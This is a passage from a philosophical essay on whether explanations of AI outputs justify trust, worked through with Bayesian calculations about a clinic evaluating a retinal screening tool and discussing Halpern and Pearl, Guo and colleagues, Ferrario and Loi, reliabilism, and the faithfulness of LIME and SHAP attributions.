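Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, accept Halpern and Pearl's first condition and reject the other three. They start from a conversation in which a speaker answers a listener's "why?" with "because X". The listener keeps only the situations in which X was an actual cause of the fact he asked about, and rescales his probabilities. In their version of the story, Alice has come back from Rome with a tan. Suppose Bob gives equal probability to the same five possibilities, with Rome in place of the Canaries,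 so that he puts the chance of sun in Rome at 3/5. If Alice merely mentions that she was in Rome, three possibilities remain and the chance of sun rises to 2/3. Bob learns more if she says that she is tanned *because* she was in Rome, since only two possibilities then remain, both with sun, and he can be certain of it.

Bob becomes certain because he assumes that what Alice says is true. A clinic cannot assume this when a vendor tells it why a photograph was flagged. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) makes a related criticism of Halpern and Pearl, who do not discuss mismatches between the two parties' beliefs or whether the explainer's own beliefs are adequate.

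Even with an honest vendor, these accounts answer a different question from the clinic's. Bob can see the tan, and the ophthalmologist can see that the tool flagged the photograph, but she does not know whether the tool keeps its contract. In Chajewska and Halpern's terms, she needs a reason for a belief, and an explanation of the result is useful to her only as evidence. That evidence can count for or against the tool. They mention experiments in which medical students trusted a diagnostic system more when it came with explanations, but were also more confident about disagreeing with it when the explanations did not adequately cover the case.

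### Trust with it, no trust without it

Under the obvious counterfactual definition, an explanation makes a difference if the trustor trusts the system with the explanation and would not trust it without one. This is the "but-for" test that lawyers and philosophers use for causes, and it has well-known flaws.

Suppose the vendor gives the ophthalmologist both highlights and an audit report. As before, her odds start at 4:1 and must rise above 9:1 for her to trust the tool. Suppose also that each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 and that their errors are independent. Either one alone would raise her odds to 12:1, and together they raise them to 36:1. She would therefore still trust the tool if either one were removed. By the simple definition, neither made a difference, although she would not have trusted the tool if she had received neither.

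Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case, in which two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match alone would have burned it down. They count each match as a cause because the fire would have depended on that match if the other had not been dropped. In the same way, the highlights count as a cause of the ophthalmologist's trust because the trust would have depended on them if there had been no audit.

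This repair suits someone who wants to know why the clinic came to trust the tool. It is less helpful to a clinic that already has the audit and is deciding whether to pay for highlights. Recording who trusts the tool before and after each explanation, as Kearns's test would suggest, does not help either, because the result depends on the order in which the vendor happened to send its emails, which should not matter. In this example, all the credit goes to whichever evidence arrives first. If each piece of evidence had a likelihood ratio of only 2, the odds would go from 4:1 to 8:1 and then to 16:1, and all the credit would go to whichever arrived second.

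A different problem is that an explanation with no content can pass the counterfactual test. "The tool flagged this photograph because its software rated the eye as diseased" merely restates the result, but it passes if a nurse finds it reassuring and begins to trust the tool. Gärdenfors's definition has a similar flaw. Chajewska and Halpern point out that it allows "E and the coin lands heads" as an explanation of E and gives this explanation the highest possible explanatory power, because E is certain once one assumes E.

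Halpern and Pearl's conditions exclude that answer. The coin is superfluous, so the conjunction fails condition 3. E alone fails condition 4, because the agent already knows it. But a stricter definition of explanation does not determine how trust should change, because that depends on the likelihood ratio. The nurse's sentence has a ratio of 1, since any vendor could attach it to any tool. Detecting this requires comparing her response with that of someone who knows how often good and bad tools come with such a sentence.

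### The value of a signal

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this comparison with decision theory. They specify the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the utility of each action in each state. A signal is any information that the decision-maker receives before acting. An ideal reasoner knows the joint distribution, that is, how often each signal occurs together with each state. She updates by Bayes' rule and takes the best action after each signal. Her expected utility is

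R(V) = the sum, over every signal v, of P(v) × the expected utility of the best action given v.

Without a signal, she has to choose the one action that is best on average, and her expected utility is R(∅). The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅).

For the clinic, let the state be whether the tool keeps its contract, and keep the earlier gain of 1, loss of 9 and prior of 0.8. Without a signal, the ophthalmologist reads every photograph by hand, so R(∅) is 0. Now suppose that 90% of good tools and 30% of bad ones would produce convincing highlights. If she relies on the tool only when she sees convincing highlights, she expects

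(0.8 × 0.9 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.3 × 9) = 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18.

The highlights are worth 0.18 units to her. If 60% of bad tools could produce them, the same calculation would give −0.36, so she would keep reading by hand and the highlights would be worth nothing.

The calculation also helps with the overdetermined case. Suppose the ophthalmologist has already seen the favourable audit, her odds are 12:1, and she is going to rely on the tool, from which she expects 0.23 units. Convincing highlights would not change her decision, but unconvincing ones would cut her odds to about 1.7:1 and stop her from relying on it. Averaged over both outcomes, she expects 0.62 units if she looks at the highlights first. They are therefore worth 0.39 units even after the audit has persuaded her, which is more than they were worth before it. The but-for test misses this value because it is applied only to the highlights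 the vendor actually produced, not to those that might have changed her decision.

### Three measures of an explanation's value

Guo and colleagues mostly study decisions about single cases, where the unknown state is something like a patient's disease. They define three measures.

The theoretic value of explanation is the most anyone could gain from the information about the case. It equals R(X) − R(∅), where X stands for all the features of the case, such as the patient's radiograph and records. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people do not already capture. To estimate it, the researchers collect the decisions people make without the explanation, let an ideal reasoner use those decisions as a signal, and subtract her expected utility from R(X). The behavioural value is the change in people's performance when they receive the explanation, and measuring it requires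 an experiment.

In Guo and colleagues' medical example, which uses a database of chest radiographs, a physician has to decide whether to perform an invasive biopsy on a patient who may have a heart condition. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. The theoretic value is about 0.12, or roughly 25% of what an ideal reasoner would score without looking at any patient's data. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations could help.

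The 0.12 is a rather weak sign, because it is a property of the decision and the patient data and would be the same for a brilliant explanation and a useless one. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it lets researchers rule out unpromising tasks before they build anything. They then estimate how much four kinds of explanation convey by themselves. Showing a similar past case conveyed more than LIME or SHAP, two methods that score parts of the input by importance, but every kind fell well short of 0.12. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. However, the "human" decisions came from a rule-based program applied to radiologists' reports, and Guo and colleagues chose the score of 0.5 for demonstration. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation but gives little evidence of what physicians would gain.

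Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with people. In one, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, a task they were poor at. Heatmaps over the words improved their accuracy by 0.10, and heatmaps over randomly chosen words by 0.07. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations barely changed their accuracy, and one type made it slightly worse for beer reviews. The measures fit this pattern, since the explanations of product reviews added almost nothing to the information people were already using. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the disappointing result, although they applied it after the fact.

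### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing

The most striking result in the paper is Proposition 1. If an explanation Z is computed only from the features X and the model's prediction Ŷ, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem of David Blackwell's on comparing sources of information, but Bayes' rule is enough to see why it holds. For any state s,

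P(s | x, ŷ, z) is proportional to P(s | x, ŷ) × P(z | x, ŷ, s).

The last factor is the probability of this explanation given the features, the prediction and the state. Because the explanation is a fixed function of the features and the prediction, that probability is 1 whether the patient is ill or healthy. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the explanation does not change the reasoner's beliefs or her best action.

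Anyone who claims that an explanation helps has to say which of Proposition 1's assumptions fails for the trustor they have in mind. The proposition doesn't show that explanations are useless. By the same reasoning, as Guo and colleagues state in a corollary, anyone who has every feature the model uses and knows the joint distribution gains nothing from the model's prediction either. An ideal reasoner would know how often each possible photograph of a retina comes from a diseased eye, so she would have no use for a screening tool, with or without an explanation.

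### Limited reasoners

The assumption that people extract all the information in what they see is plainly false. A tired ophthalmologist may overlook a small haemorrhage near the edge of a photograph, even though it is visible there. A highlight adds no information beyond what is in the photograph, but it can still make her look in the right place.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of reasoner that an explanation could help in this way. A misinformed reasoner works from a noisy version of the features, and may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the disease than how millions of pixels do. A misoptimizing reasoner has the right beliefs but does not reliably choose the best action. An explanation may help her judge whether the prediction is correct, and so when to follow it.

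Both need some prior knowledge. Someone who has no idea how either the photographs or the tool's results relate to disease cannot appraise the result or the highlights. An explanation could help this person only if it directly conveyed information about the disease, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

People's limited reasoning is a good reason to show them explanations, but it also makes the effects hard to predict from theory. Someone who misses things in a photograph can also misread a highlight, so the behavioural value of an explanation can be negative. When a highlight does help the ophthalmologist spot a haemorrhage, it improves her diagnosis of that patient, but it may give her very little evidence about whether the tool keeps its contract.

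### Two models with the same output

The assumption that the trustor knows the system also fails. For example, two models might be trained on photographs from a large hospital where one camera leaves a bright ring at the edge of the image. Model A responds to lesions, while Model B responds to the ring because staff used that camera for most of the diabetic patients. The vendor shows the ophthalmologist a photograph with both a lesion and a ring, and the tool gives it a score of 0.93, as either model would have.

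The clinic's own camera leaves no ring, so Model A would keep the contract there and Model B would break it. She therefore wants to know which model is inside the tool. The photograph and the score are equally probable under both models, so they leave her odds at 4:1 in favour of A. But the vendor's software computes the highlights from the model's internal workings, so they would tend to fall on the lesion for A and on the ring for B. If they fall on the lesion 90% of the time for A and 30% for B, seeing them there has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises her odds to 12:1, past the threshold.

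This is consistent with Proposition 1. Its proof requires the explanation to be equally probable in every state, given the features and the prediction. That condition does not hold when the unknown state is the model itself and the explanation depends on the model's internals.

Halpern and Pearl's definition can handle this kind of uncertainty too. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that one can add a special variable whose value determines which causal model is true, and treat doubt about the model like doubt about any other fact. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) assigns probabilities to the causal models and situations that an agent considers possible. In its example of a forest fire, lightning alone or a dropped match alone is an explanation relative to one state of knowledge, but relative to another, only the two together are an explanation.

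Guo and colleagues study a case where the unknown state is which of two language models produced a reply. They trained one model on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones, and the task was to identify the model from the prompt, the reply and an explanation. The explanations described one to five patterns that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler parts, had identified as important. For an ideal reasoner, three patterns alone conveyed all but about 4% of the attainable value. The researchers used another language model as the auditor and did not test humans. Its accuracy rose by only 0.02 with three patterns and 0.04 with five, so it left most of the useful information unused.

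The ophthalmologist may learn more by running the tool on photographs of diseased eyes from her own camera than by looking at highlights. If Model A flags 95% of the photographs and Model B flags 10%, a single positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, about three times that of the highlights, and she can repeat the test. But she has to think of the test first. Highlights on the ring would show her what to test, even if she would be unwise to rely on them alone.

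Suppose instead that A and B agreed on every photograph the contract covers. Either both would meet the contract or neither would, so learning which one the vendor had sold her should not change her trust under that contract. An explanation of how the tool works can add to what she knows from testing only if the models she thinks it might be would behave differently in some case that the contract covers but she has not tested. For example, the clinic might replace its camera next year, and it has no photographs from the new one yet.

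## Tie the change in belief to the system's trustworthiness

A slick demonstration might raise the ophthalmologist's probability that the tool meets its contract from 0.8 to 0.95, past her threshold of 0.9. If a similar demonstration of a tool that misses half the diseased eyes would have persuaded her just as much, she has learned nothing about the one she is evaluating. An account based only on the change in her belief cannot distinguish this from real learning, so it also needs a condition on how her belief depends on what the tool can do.

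### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines trust in a system as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. The test is to imagine making the system better or worse at keeping its contract while leaving everything else alone, an intervention like those in Woodward's definition of a cause. If the trust would change as a result, it is warranted.

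The paper illustrates unwarranted trust with a person who trusts a system because its interface is polished. This person will often be right, because a developer with a large budget can pay for both a polished interface and an accurate model. But the interface does not make the model accurate. If an engineer secretly degraded the model without changing the interface, the person would trust it as much as before. The paper cites a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy, and an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

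Under Bayes' rule, the interface can still be evidence. Suppose that 60% of good tools and 40% of bad ones have polished screens. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the ophthalmologist should raise her probability that the tool is good from 0.8 to about 0.86 on seeing a polished screen. Her new belief is reasonable, but by the causal test any trust it produces is unwarranted. The causal test seems the safer guide for someone buying from a vendor. Vendors who know that clinics judge tools by their screens can spend more on screens, which will raise the 40%. The screens will also look the same after a faulty update.

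Unwarranted trust need not end badly. If a clinic buys a tool because of its screens and the tool happens to be excellent, the clinic will never feel betrayed, but only because it was lucky. The causal test also applies to distrust, which is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. Accurate highlights that reveal a camera artefact and lead the ophthalmologist to distrust a bad tool therefore count as a success, whereas under Kearns's stated aim they were a failure.

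### When bad tools look good

Suppose the vendor shows the ophthalmologist highlights that look right to her. Her prior of 0.8 means she expects 80 out of 100 tools like this one to keep the contract and 20 to break it. Her conclusion should depend on how many of those 20 would have produced highlights that look just as good.

| Share of good and bad tools whose highlights look right | Good tools that look right | Bad tools that look right | Her probability afterwards |
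|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 76 | 18 | 76/94, or 0.81 |
| 95% and 30% | 76 | 6 | 76/82, or 0.93 |

In the first case, the highlights are almost worthless. If she relied on all 94 tools that looked right, she would gain 76 units from the good ones and lose 162 from the bad ones. In the second case, her probability crosses the threshold of 0.9, and she would gain 76 units and lose 54 by relying on the 82 tools. The highlights on her screen may be identical in both cases, so she can only learn which case she is in if someone has tested the explanation method on tools known to be bad.

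Looking at more photographs is unlikely to make up for weak evidence, because the errors are probably not independent. If they were, 15 convincing photographs in a row would just bring her to the threshold, even at 95% and 90%. But a vendor whose software finds lesions and colours them in, whatever the network is doing, will produce good highlights on every photograph, so the fifteenth adds nothing to what she learned from the first.

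These numbers also show a weakness in the causal definition. Suppose the ophthalmologist trusts any tool whose highlights look right. In the first case, replacing a good tool with a bad one would lower the chance that she trusts it from 95% to 90%. Her trust depends slightly on the tool's trustworthiness, so it would count as warranted under a yes-or-no definition, even though she should not be relying on the tool.

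The paper measures the degree of warranted trust by the size of the change in trust, which would be 5 percentage points in the first case and 65 in the second. This is better, but it can still mislead. If 5% of good tools and 0.1% of bad ones could obtain a certificate, swapping a good tool for a bad one would change the chance of a certificate by only 4.9 points. But the likelihood ratio would be 50, and a tool with the certificate would deserve a probability of about 0.995 of being good.

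### Two routes to warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two ways in which a system's trustworthiness can cause trust. The first, intrinsic trust, comes from the system's reasoning. The user must understand how the system really reaches its results, and that process must match her prior ideas of good reasoning. The paper compares this to a patient who trusts a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies. The patient need not understand the studies, but must know that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims.

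An explanation can therefore be accurate and easy to follow and still produce no intrinsic trust. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree, which reaches its result through a short series of yes-or-no questions, but can't tell whether those are the right questions without knowing which ones a specialist ought to ask. Sometimes a modest expectation is enough to judge by, such as that a program evaluating a text should not base its decision on the number of commas.

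The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that this requirement defeats the purpose of explaining machine learning. According to Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Robbins argues that only someone who knows which considerations are acceptable can use an explanation, and anyone who knows that could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down the rules for making it. Most people can tell whether someone has recognised a cat on the right basis, but nobody has written a precise definition of what a cat looks like. Buijsman's reply seems correct, because an ophthalmologist can recognise a lesion in a highlighted area even if she could not write a program that finds lesions.

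More seriously, her ideas of good reasoning may be wrong. The paper calls a model more trustworthy when its process matches what the user expects. This conflicts with the paper's own definition of trustworthiness, because one doctor's expectations cannot change how many diseased eyes a tool detects. A match is only evidence of trustworthiness, and its strength depends on how accurate the expectations are. A tool might detect the disease early from a pattern that no ophthalmologist has noticed. Its highlights would then look wrong to her, and she would distrust a good tool.

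Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has made correct diagnoses for many years. The paper describes it as essentially trust in the evaluation. It requires both a trustworthy model and an evaluation that the model can pass only if it can keep the contract. If this requirement is taken literally, a bad tool could never pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would be infinite. No finite test achieves this, but some come much closer than others.

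The paper mentions three sources of such evidence. An expert can examine the system on behalf of other people. Results from actual use are the most realistic, but nobody can choose which cases come up, and the correct answers may be missing. A test set, a collection of cases with known answers, is less realistic, but people can design it to test one clause of a contract, for example by comparing a system's performance for people of different races. For any test to be valid, its data must represent the cases that the contract covers, those cases must not change much over time, and a good score must imply that the system can keep the contract. Photographs from the hospital whose camera left a ring on them would not meet the first condition for the clinic, because a tool that relied on the ring would pass a test at the hospital.

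### Ferrario and Loi's stronger condition

Ferrario and Loi think warranted trust is not enough. Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and we can't determine how much trust is right just from knowing that trustworthiness causes it. A physician's trust might rise whenever a tool improves and still be far too high throughout.

The ophthalmologist's numbers support this objection. Highlights that look right for 95% of good tools and 30% of bad ones raise her probability that the tool is good from 0.8 to 0.93, but someone with a prior of 0.5 should only reach 0.76. If both start to rely on the tool, its trustworthiness causally influences them in the same way, but only the ophthalmologist is right to rely on it. The correct level of trust depends on the prior and the stakes as well as on the causal link.

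Ferrario and Loi therefore add a condition about reasons. They hold that explainability fosters trust in AI if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads people to monitor the system less. To support the belief, the explanation must be both a good reason for it and part of its cause. In their example of trust that is warranted but not justified, a physician stops checking a system's results because a new feature lets users see summary statistics of its training data.

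They set aside the opposite case, where trust is justified but not warranted, as being of little practical interest. But it could easily arise with software. Suppose a laboratory tests the screening tool thoroughly, and the vendor then replaces the model in an unannounced update. The new model also happens to be good. The clinic's belief in the tool is true and rests on a good reason, but the new model played no part in producing that belief. If the update had ruined the tool, the clinic would still have believed in it. To avoid this, a clinic needs a way to find out when the model changes.

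### Whether explanations can justify a user's trust

Ferrario and Loi doubt that, by their own standard, explanations contribute to a user's trust in an AI. One reason is that a doctor who consults an explanation is still monitoring the tool. Another is that hospitals can measure a tool's reliability by testing it, without explaining anything. They add, convincingly, that nobody should consider an explainable model that has passed a few tests more reliable than an unexplained one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

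Ferrario and Loi's wider conclusion is less secure. They imagine a patient who learns that developers used explanation methods to test and calibrate an AI, and who takes this as a reason to trust it. They reply that explanations are not necessary for assessing reliability, since the developers could have assessed it in other ways. But evidence can help justify a belief without being necessary for it. For example, a clinic with a new camera may have only a few photographs of diseased eyes on which to test the tool. Suppose the highlights on those photographs are three times as likely to look right if the tool is good as if it is bad. Highlights that look right then justify a higher probability that the tool is good, even though passing a larger test would justify a higher one still.

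They also consider the objection that monitoring can build trust, because someone who has checked a system for a while and found nothing wrong has reason to check it less. They reply that explainability can increase trust in later interactions only if it made the system more reliable during debugging. This seems wrong. A mechanic who inspects a car's brakes and finds no fault has not improved the car, but the owner now has a better reason to drive it. Similarly, inspecting highlights can reveal that a tool was already good.

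Their doubt is still justified in many practical cases, because their condition requires less monitoring as well as more confidence. When the ophthalmologist could check results easily, doing so was worthwhile until her probability that the tool was good passed about 0.983. Highlights that look right for 95% of good tools and 30% of bad ones raise that probability to 0.93. She has good reason to be more confident, but she should keep checking, so by Ferrario and Loi's definition the highlights have not fostered her trust.

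### Trusting the doctor and the tool together

Ferrario and Loi think that explanations can do more for people who do not use the tool. A patient usually relies on a doctor who uses an AI, and they call the doctor and the AI together the "AI-user dyad". This pair can be more reliable than the AI alone if the doctor catches some of the AI's mistakes. Ferrario and Loi therefore accept the seemingly paradoxical conclusion that the public can trust such an AI only if at least some of its users do not trust it completely.

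In their example, an experienced dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the AI because it is more accurate, on average, than doctors with his experience. An explanation then shows him that the pixels that mattered most to the AI's prediction are far from the lesion. Since those pixels are unlikely to have anything to do with cancer, he follows his own judgement.

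Whether this policy helps patients depends on how often the highlights miss the lesion when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the dermatologist and the AI disagree about 100 images, and the AI is right about 60 of them. If he always deferred to the AI, the pair would be right 60 times. Suppose instead that he overrules the AI whenever the highlights miss the lesion, which happens for 10% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. He then overrules 6 correct predictions and 20 wrong ones, so the pair is right 74 times. If the highlights miss the lesion for only 15% of the wrong predictions, he overrules 6 correct predictions and 6 wrong ones, and the time he spent checking the highlights has not made the pair more accurate.

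The pair therefore benefits only if the highlights help the dermatologist tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. But highlights that do this also carry information about the AI. If they began to miss the lesion in half of all images, he would have reason to suspect that the AI was failing more often, even before he knew any of the diagnoses. This makes it difficult to hold, as Ferrario and Loi do, that explanations can indicate the pair's reliability but hardly the AI's own.

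Ferrario and Loi also treat the two differently because tests of an AI on its own are common, while data on how well particular doctors work with it are scarce, and hospitals are unlikely to show such data to patients. They suggest that explainability can stand in for the missing data. However, a patient who hears that her doctor can see explanations learns something about how well the doctor works with the AI only if doctors with explanations tend to do better than doctors without them, and establishing that would require some of the missing data. Ferrario and Loi present their view as an argument from first principles and call for empirical research, which is most needed for the claim about public trust.

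von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, widens the object of trust further and recommends making the whole social and technical setting around an AI worthy of trust. For the clinic's patients, that setting would include the person who takes the photographs and whoever calls patients back after a positive result.

### Whether a track record is enough

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a good track record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version of this view, called computational reliabilism, to medicine. Their example is an imaginary black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing a given dose is right because the system gives trustworthy results most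 of the time.

They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis shows that the results do not depend on some quirk of the model;
- there is a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- experts have judged and approved the system.

None of these requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma stress expert judgement for medicine, partly because a system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. They mention Watson for Oncology, an AI system for cancer treatment whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

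Even a short track record can be strong evidence. Suppose a good tool flags 95% of diseased eyes and a bad one flags 80%, and the clinic's tool flags all of the first 20 diseased eyes photographed with the clinic's own camera. A good tool would do this with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, and a bad one with probability 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.012. The likelihood ratio is about 31, which raises the ophthalmologist's probability that the tool is good from 0.8 to 0.99. That is enough for her to stop checking, which the highlights could not justify. If a bad tool flags 90% of diseased eyes, the ratio is only about 3, close to that of the better highlights, and she needs a larger test. She also needs to test healthy eyes, because a tool that flags every eye would pass this test.

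The philosopher Alex John London defends a similar view by comparing AI with medicines. In Buijsman's account of the argument, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Theories that seemed to explain why a treatment should work have sometimes harmed patients by making it harder to check whether it did. London concludes that doctors should choose AI systems, like treatments, by how well they perform in rigorous tests.

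Buijsman objects that a screening tool makes or supports decisions, whereas a drug does not, and that doctors can give reasons for their decisions. But a doctor's reason for prescribing lithium may simply be that it has helped similar patients, and a clinic with good test results can give the same kind of reason for using a tool. A stronger objection is that a drug stays chemically the same wherever a doctor prescribes it, while a tool can fail when a clinic buys a different camera. Patients vary too, so the difference is one of degree, but a tool's record may still apply less widely than a drug's.

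Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace a track record. Suppose that one program explains another, which is a black box. The doctor then has only an appealing picture and a belief that it represents the black box. The explaining program might leave out something important, so she would have to show that it is transparent too, which raises the same problem again. Buijsman replies that this regress is not inevitable, because some methods correctly report part of a system's behaviour. Reliabilists themselves can reply more simply that if a good record can justify belief in an unexplained diagnosis, it can also justify belief in an explanation. The doctor does not have to see inside the explaining program, as long as someone has tested how often its explanations are right.

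Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about whether transparency is necessary. They write that it "is not always necessary", but later say that it is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing an algorithm's reliability. Ferrario and Loi notice the conflict and think the first claim fits reliabilism better. It also fits the calculation, in which the ophthalmologist reached 0.99 without seeing any highlights.

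Buijsman's best point is that a track record justifies trust in a system in general, but not necessarily in a single result. A doctor may want to know whether the system is right about the patient in front of her, especially if the case is unusual. Software can flag a photograph that is unlike the training data, but it can't show whether the tool has handled it sensibly. An explanation might, if the doctor knows enough to judge it. Buijsman concedes that whether people spot more mistakes with explanations is partly an empirical question, and he does not claim to have shown that explanations are required.

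Even a justified belief does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once as a precaution. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may trust the prediction equally. In terms of the threshold, they agree about the probability but disagree about the gains and losses. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between justified belief and justified action. An account of explanation cannot close the gap, because explaining the algorithm does not show a doctor how to weigh an infection against a side effect.

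### Which kinds of trust need an explanation

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that whether trust requires explainability depends on the kind of trust. He accepts that some kinds plausibly require it, but argues that these are not appropriate for AI and that the appropriate kinds do not require explainability.

Baron gave examples in an interview for Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). Someone who trusts a friend to look after a cat may expect the friend to feel a moral obligation to do it. It is unclear whether an AI can feel moral obligations, so it is questionable whether anyone should trust one in this way. Mere reliance is at the other end. If a person found an alien device in a field and it kept suggesting recipes that suited her tastes, she could reasonably rely on it even if nobody could ever explain how it worked. She would only need to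 use it often enough to have good grounds for expecting it to keep working. He allows that an explanation would make it easier to rely on the device.

An intermediate kind of trust is "giving discretionary authority", which *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* attributes to the philosopher Philip Nickel. A doctor who trusts an AI in this sense lets it answer medical questions at its own discretion. Baron compares this to a power of attorney. People who give an AI such authority expect it to work as its makers said it should, and if it fails, they can blame the makers but not the AI.

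Ning Fan replied to Baron that these systems cannot be objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron, arguing that his case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan allows. A parallel dispute concerns AI in science. Inkeri Koskinen holds that scientists can trust one another's results only if someone can describe, on request, the basis of the classifications behind them. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that it requires full transparency from AI, and says Koskinen overlooks similarities between AI and human opacity.

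Baron seems to be right about the clinic, which needs a high enough probability that the tool will keep a stated contract. Testing can establish that. But the alien device is an easy case, because its user makes the same kind of request every day and finds out at dinner whether it has failed. A clinic that wrongly sends a patient home may not find out for years. A track record builds up slowly when failures stay hidden, and it goes out of date quickly when conditions change. In either case, an explanation that a bad tool could not easily produce is worth more.

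Another objection is that this defines trustworthiness too narrowly. *Keep Trusting* argues that a purely epistemic account of trust can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI, and that the notion should also capture the ethical values involved in designing and using a system. The clinic can partly address this by adding clauses to the contract about whether the tool works equally well for patients of different ethnic groups, or whether the vendor keeps their photographs private, if it cares about these things, and asking for evidence on each clause.

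It could also add a clause requiring the tool to explain its results, which would make explanations necessary for keeping the contract. Ferrario and Loi dismiss this as begging the question, and they are right if it is meant as an argument that explanations build trust. But people can have other reasons to want such a clause. Baron mentions a person whom the government tells to repay a welfare debt that an AI calculated. She needs an explanation she can use to challenge the decision, however often the system is right about other people.

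## Check that the explanation is true of the system

An explanation is evidence about a tool only if it depends on what the tool does. Highlights that depend on the model's behaviour would fall on the lesion 90% of the time for the model that responds to lesions and 30% of the time for the one that responds to the camera's ring, so a highlight on the lesion would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the vendor's software highlights the lesion regardless of what the model does, the ratio is 1.

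The clinic can calculate how much an occasional failure matters. Suppose the software shows what the model really responded to in a share q of photographs and colours in the lesion regardless in the rest, and the ophthalmologist can't tell which is which. The likelihood ratio of highlights on the lesion is then

(0.9q + 1 − q) / (0.3q + 1 − q).

If q is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.5 and her probability rises only from 0.8 to about 0.85. She needs a ratio of 2.25, which requires a q of at least about 0.85. Software that is right about the model in four photographs out of five would therefore leave her short of her threshold, although the highlights on her screen would look the same.

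Strictly, the explanation has to vary with the model, but it need not be true. A method that always highlighted the feature the model ignored would be just as informative as an accurate one to someone who knew it did this. However, a doctor who takes the highlights at face value needs them to be true.

### What faithfulness means and how to test it

Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what the system computes, and it has to be a matter of degree. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a full specification of the model and its training data might completely explain a decision, but nobody could understand it, and that any explanation people can understand is only approximately correct. Anyone testing an explanation for faithfulness therefore has to decide which facts about the computation it must get right.

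The ophthalmologist's approval of the highlights doesn't test whether they are true of the network, because she knows where the lesions are but not what the network computes. An engineer can test this by painting out the highlighted area and running the tool again, as in the tests of necessity and sufficiency. But this leaves a smooth patch that no real retina has, and the tool may react to the patch.

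The engineer can also change the model. She could train one network on photographs in which only lesions predict the disease and another on photographs in which only the ring does, then count how often the highlights pick out the right feature. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of language models. They trained small networks to copy an answer from the input when given one cue, and to ignore the input and answer from memory when given another. In six of the networks, they disabled components directly and confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts. Their explanation method detected the difference in those six. Such a control seems the most useful to a buyer, because it supplies the two percentages that the likelihood ratio requires.

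### LIME and SHAP

Feature attributions give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the model's output. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP starts from the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. It fills in the actual features one at a time, records how much each one changes the average, and averages these changes over every possible order.

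Suppose a tool registers only whether a photograph contains a lesion and whether it contains a ring, and flags the photograph if it contains either. The baseline is the four possible combinations, weighted equally. The tool flags three of the four, so its average output is 3/4. Now consider a photograph with a lesion and no ring. If SHAP first sets the lesion to present, the average rises by 1/4 to 1, and setting the ring to absent then changes nothing. If SHAP first sets the ring to absent, the average falls by 1/4 to 1/2, and setting the lesion to present then raises it by 1/2. The lesion's score is the average of 1/4 and 1/2, or 3/8, and the score for the ring's absence is the average of 0 and −1/4, or −1/8.

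The −1/8 correctly describes averages, but it could easily mislead someone about this photograph. Because the lesion is there, the tool will flag the photograph with or without a ring.

### Minimal sets of sufficient features

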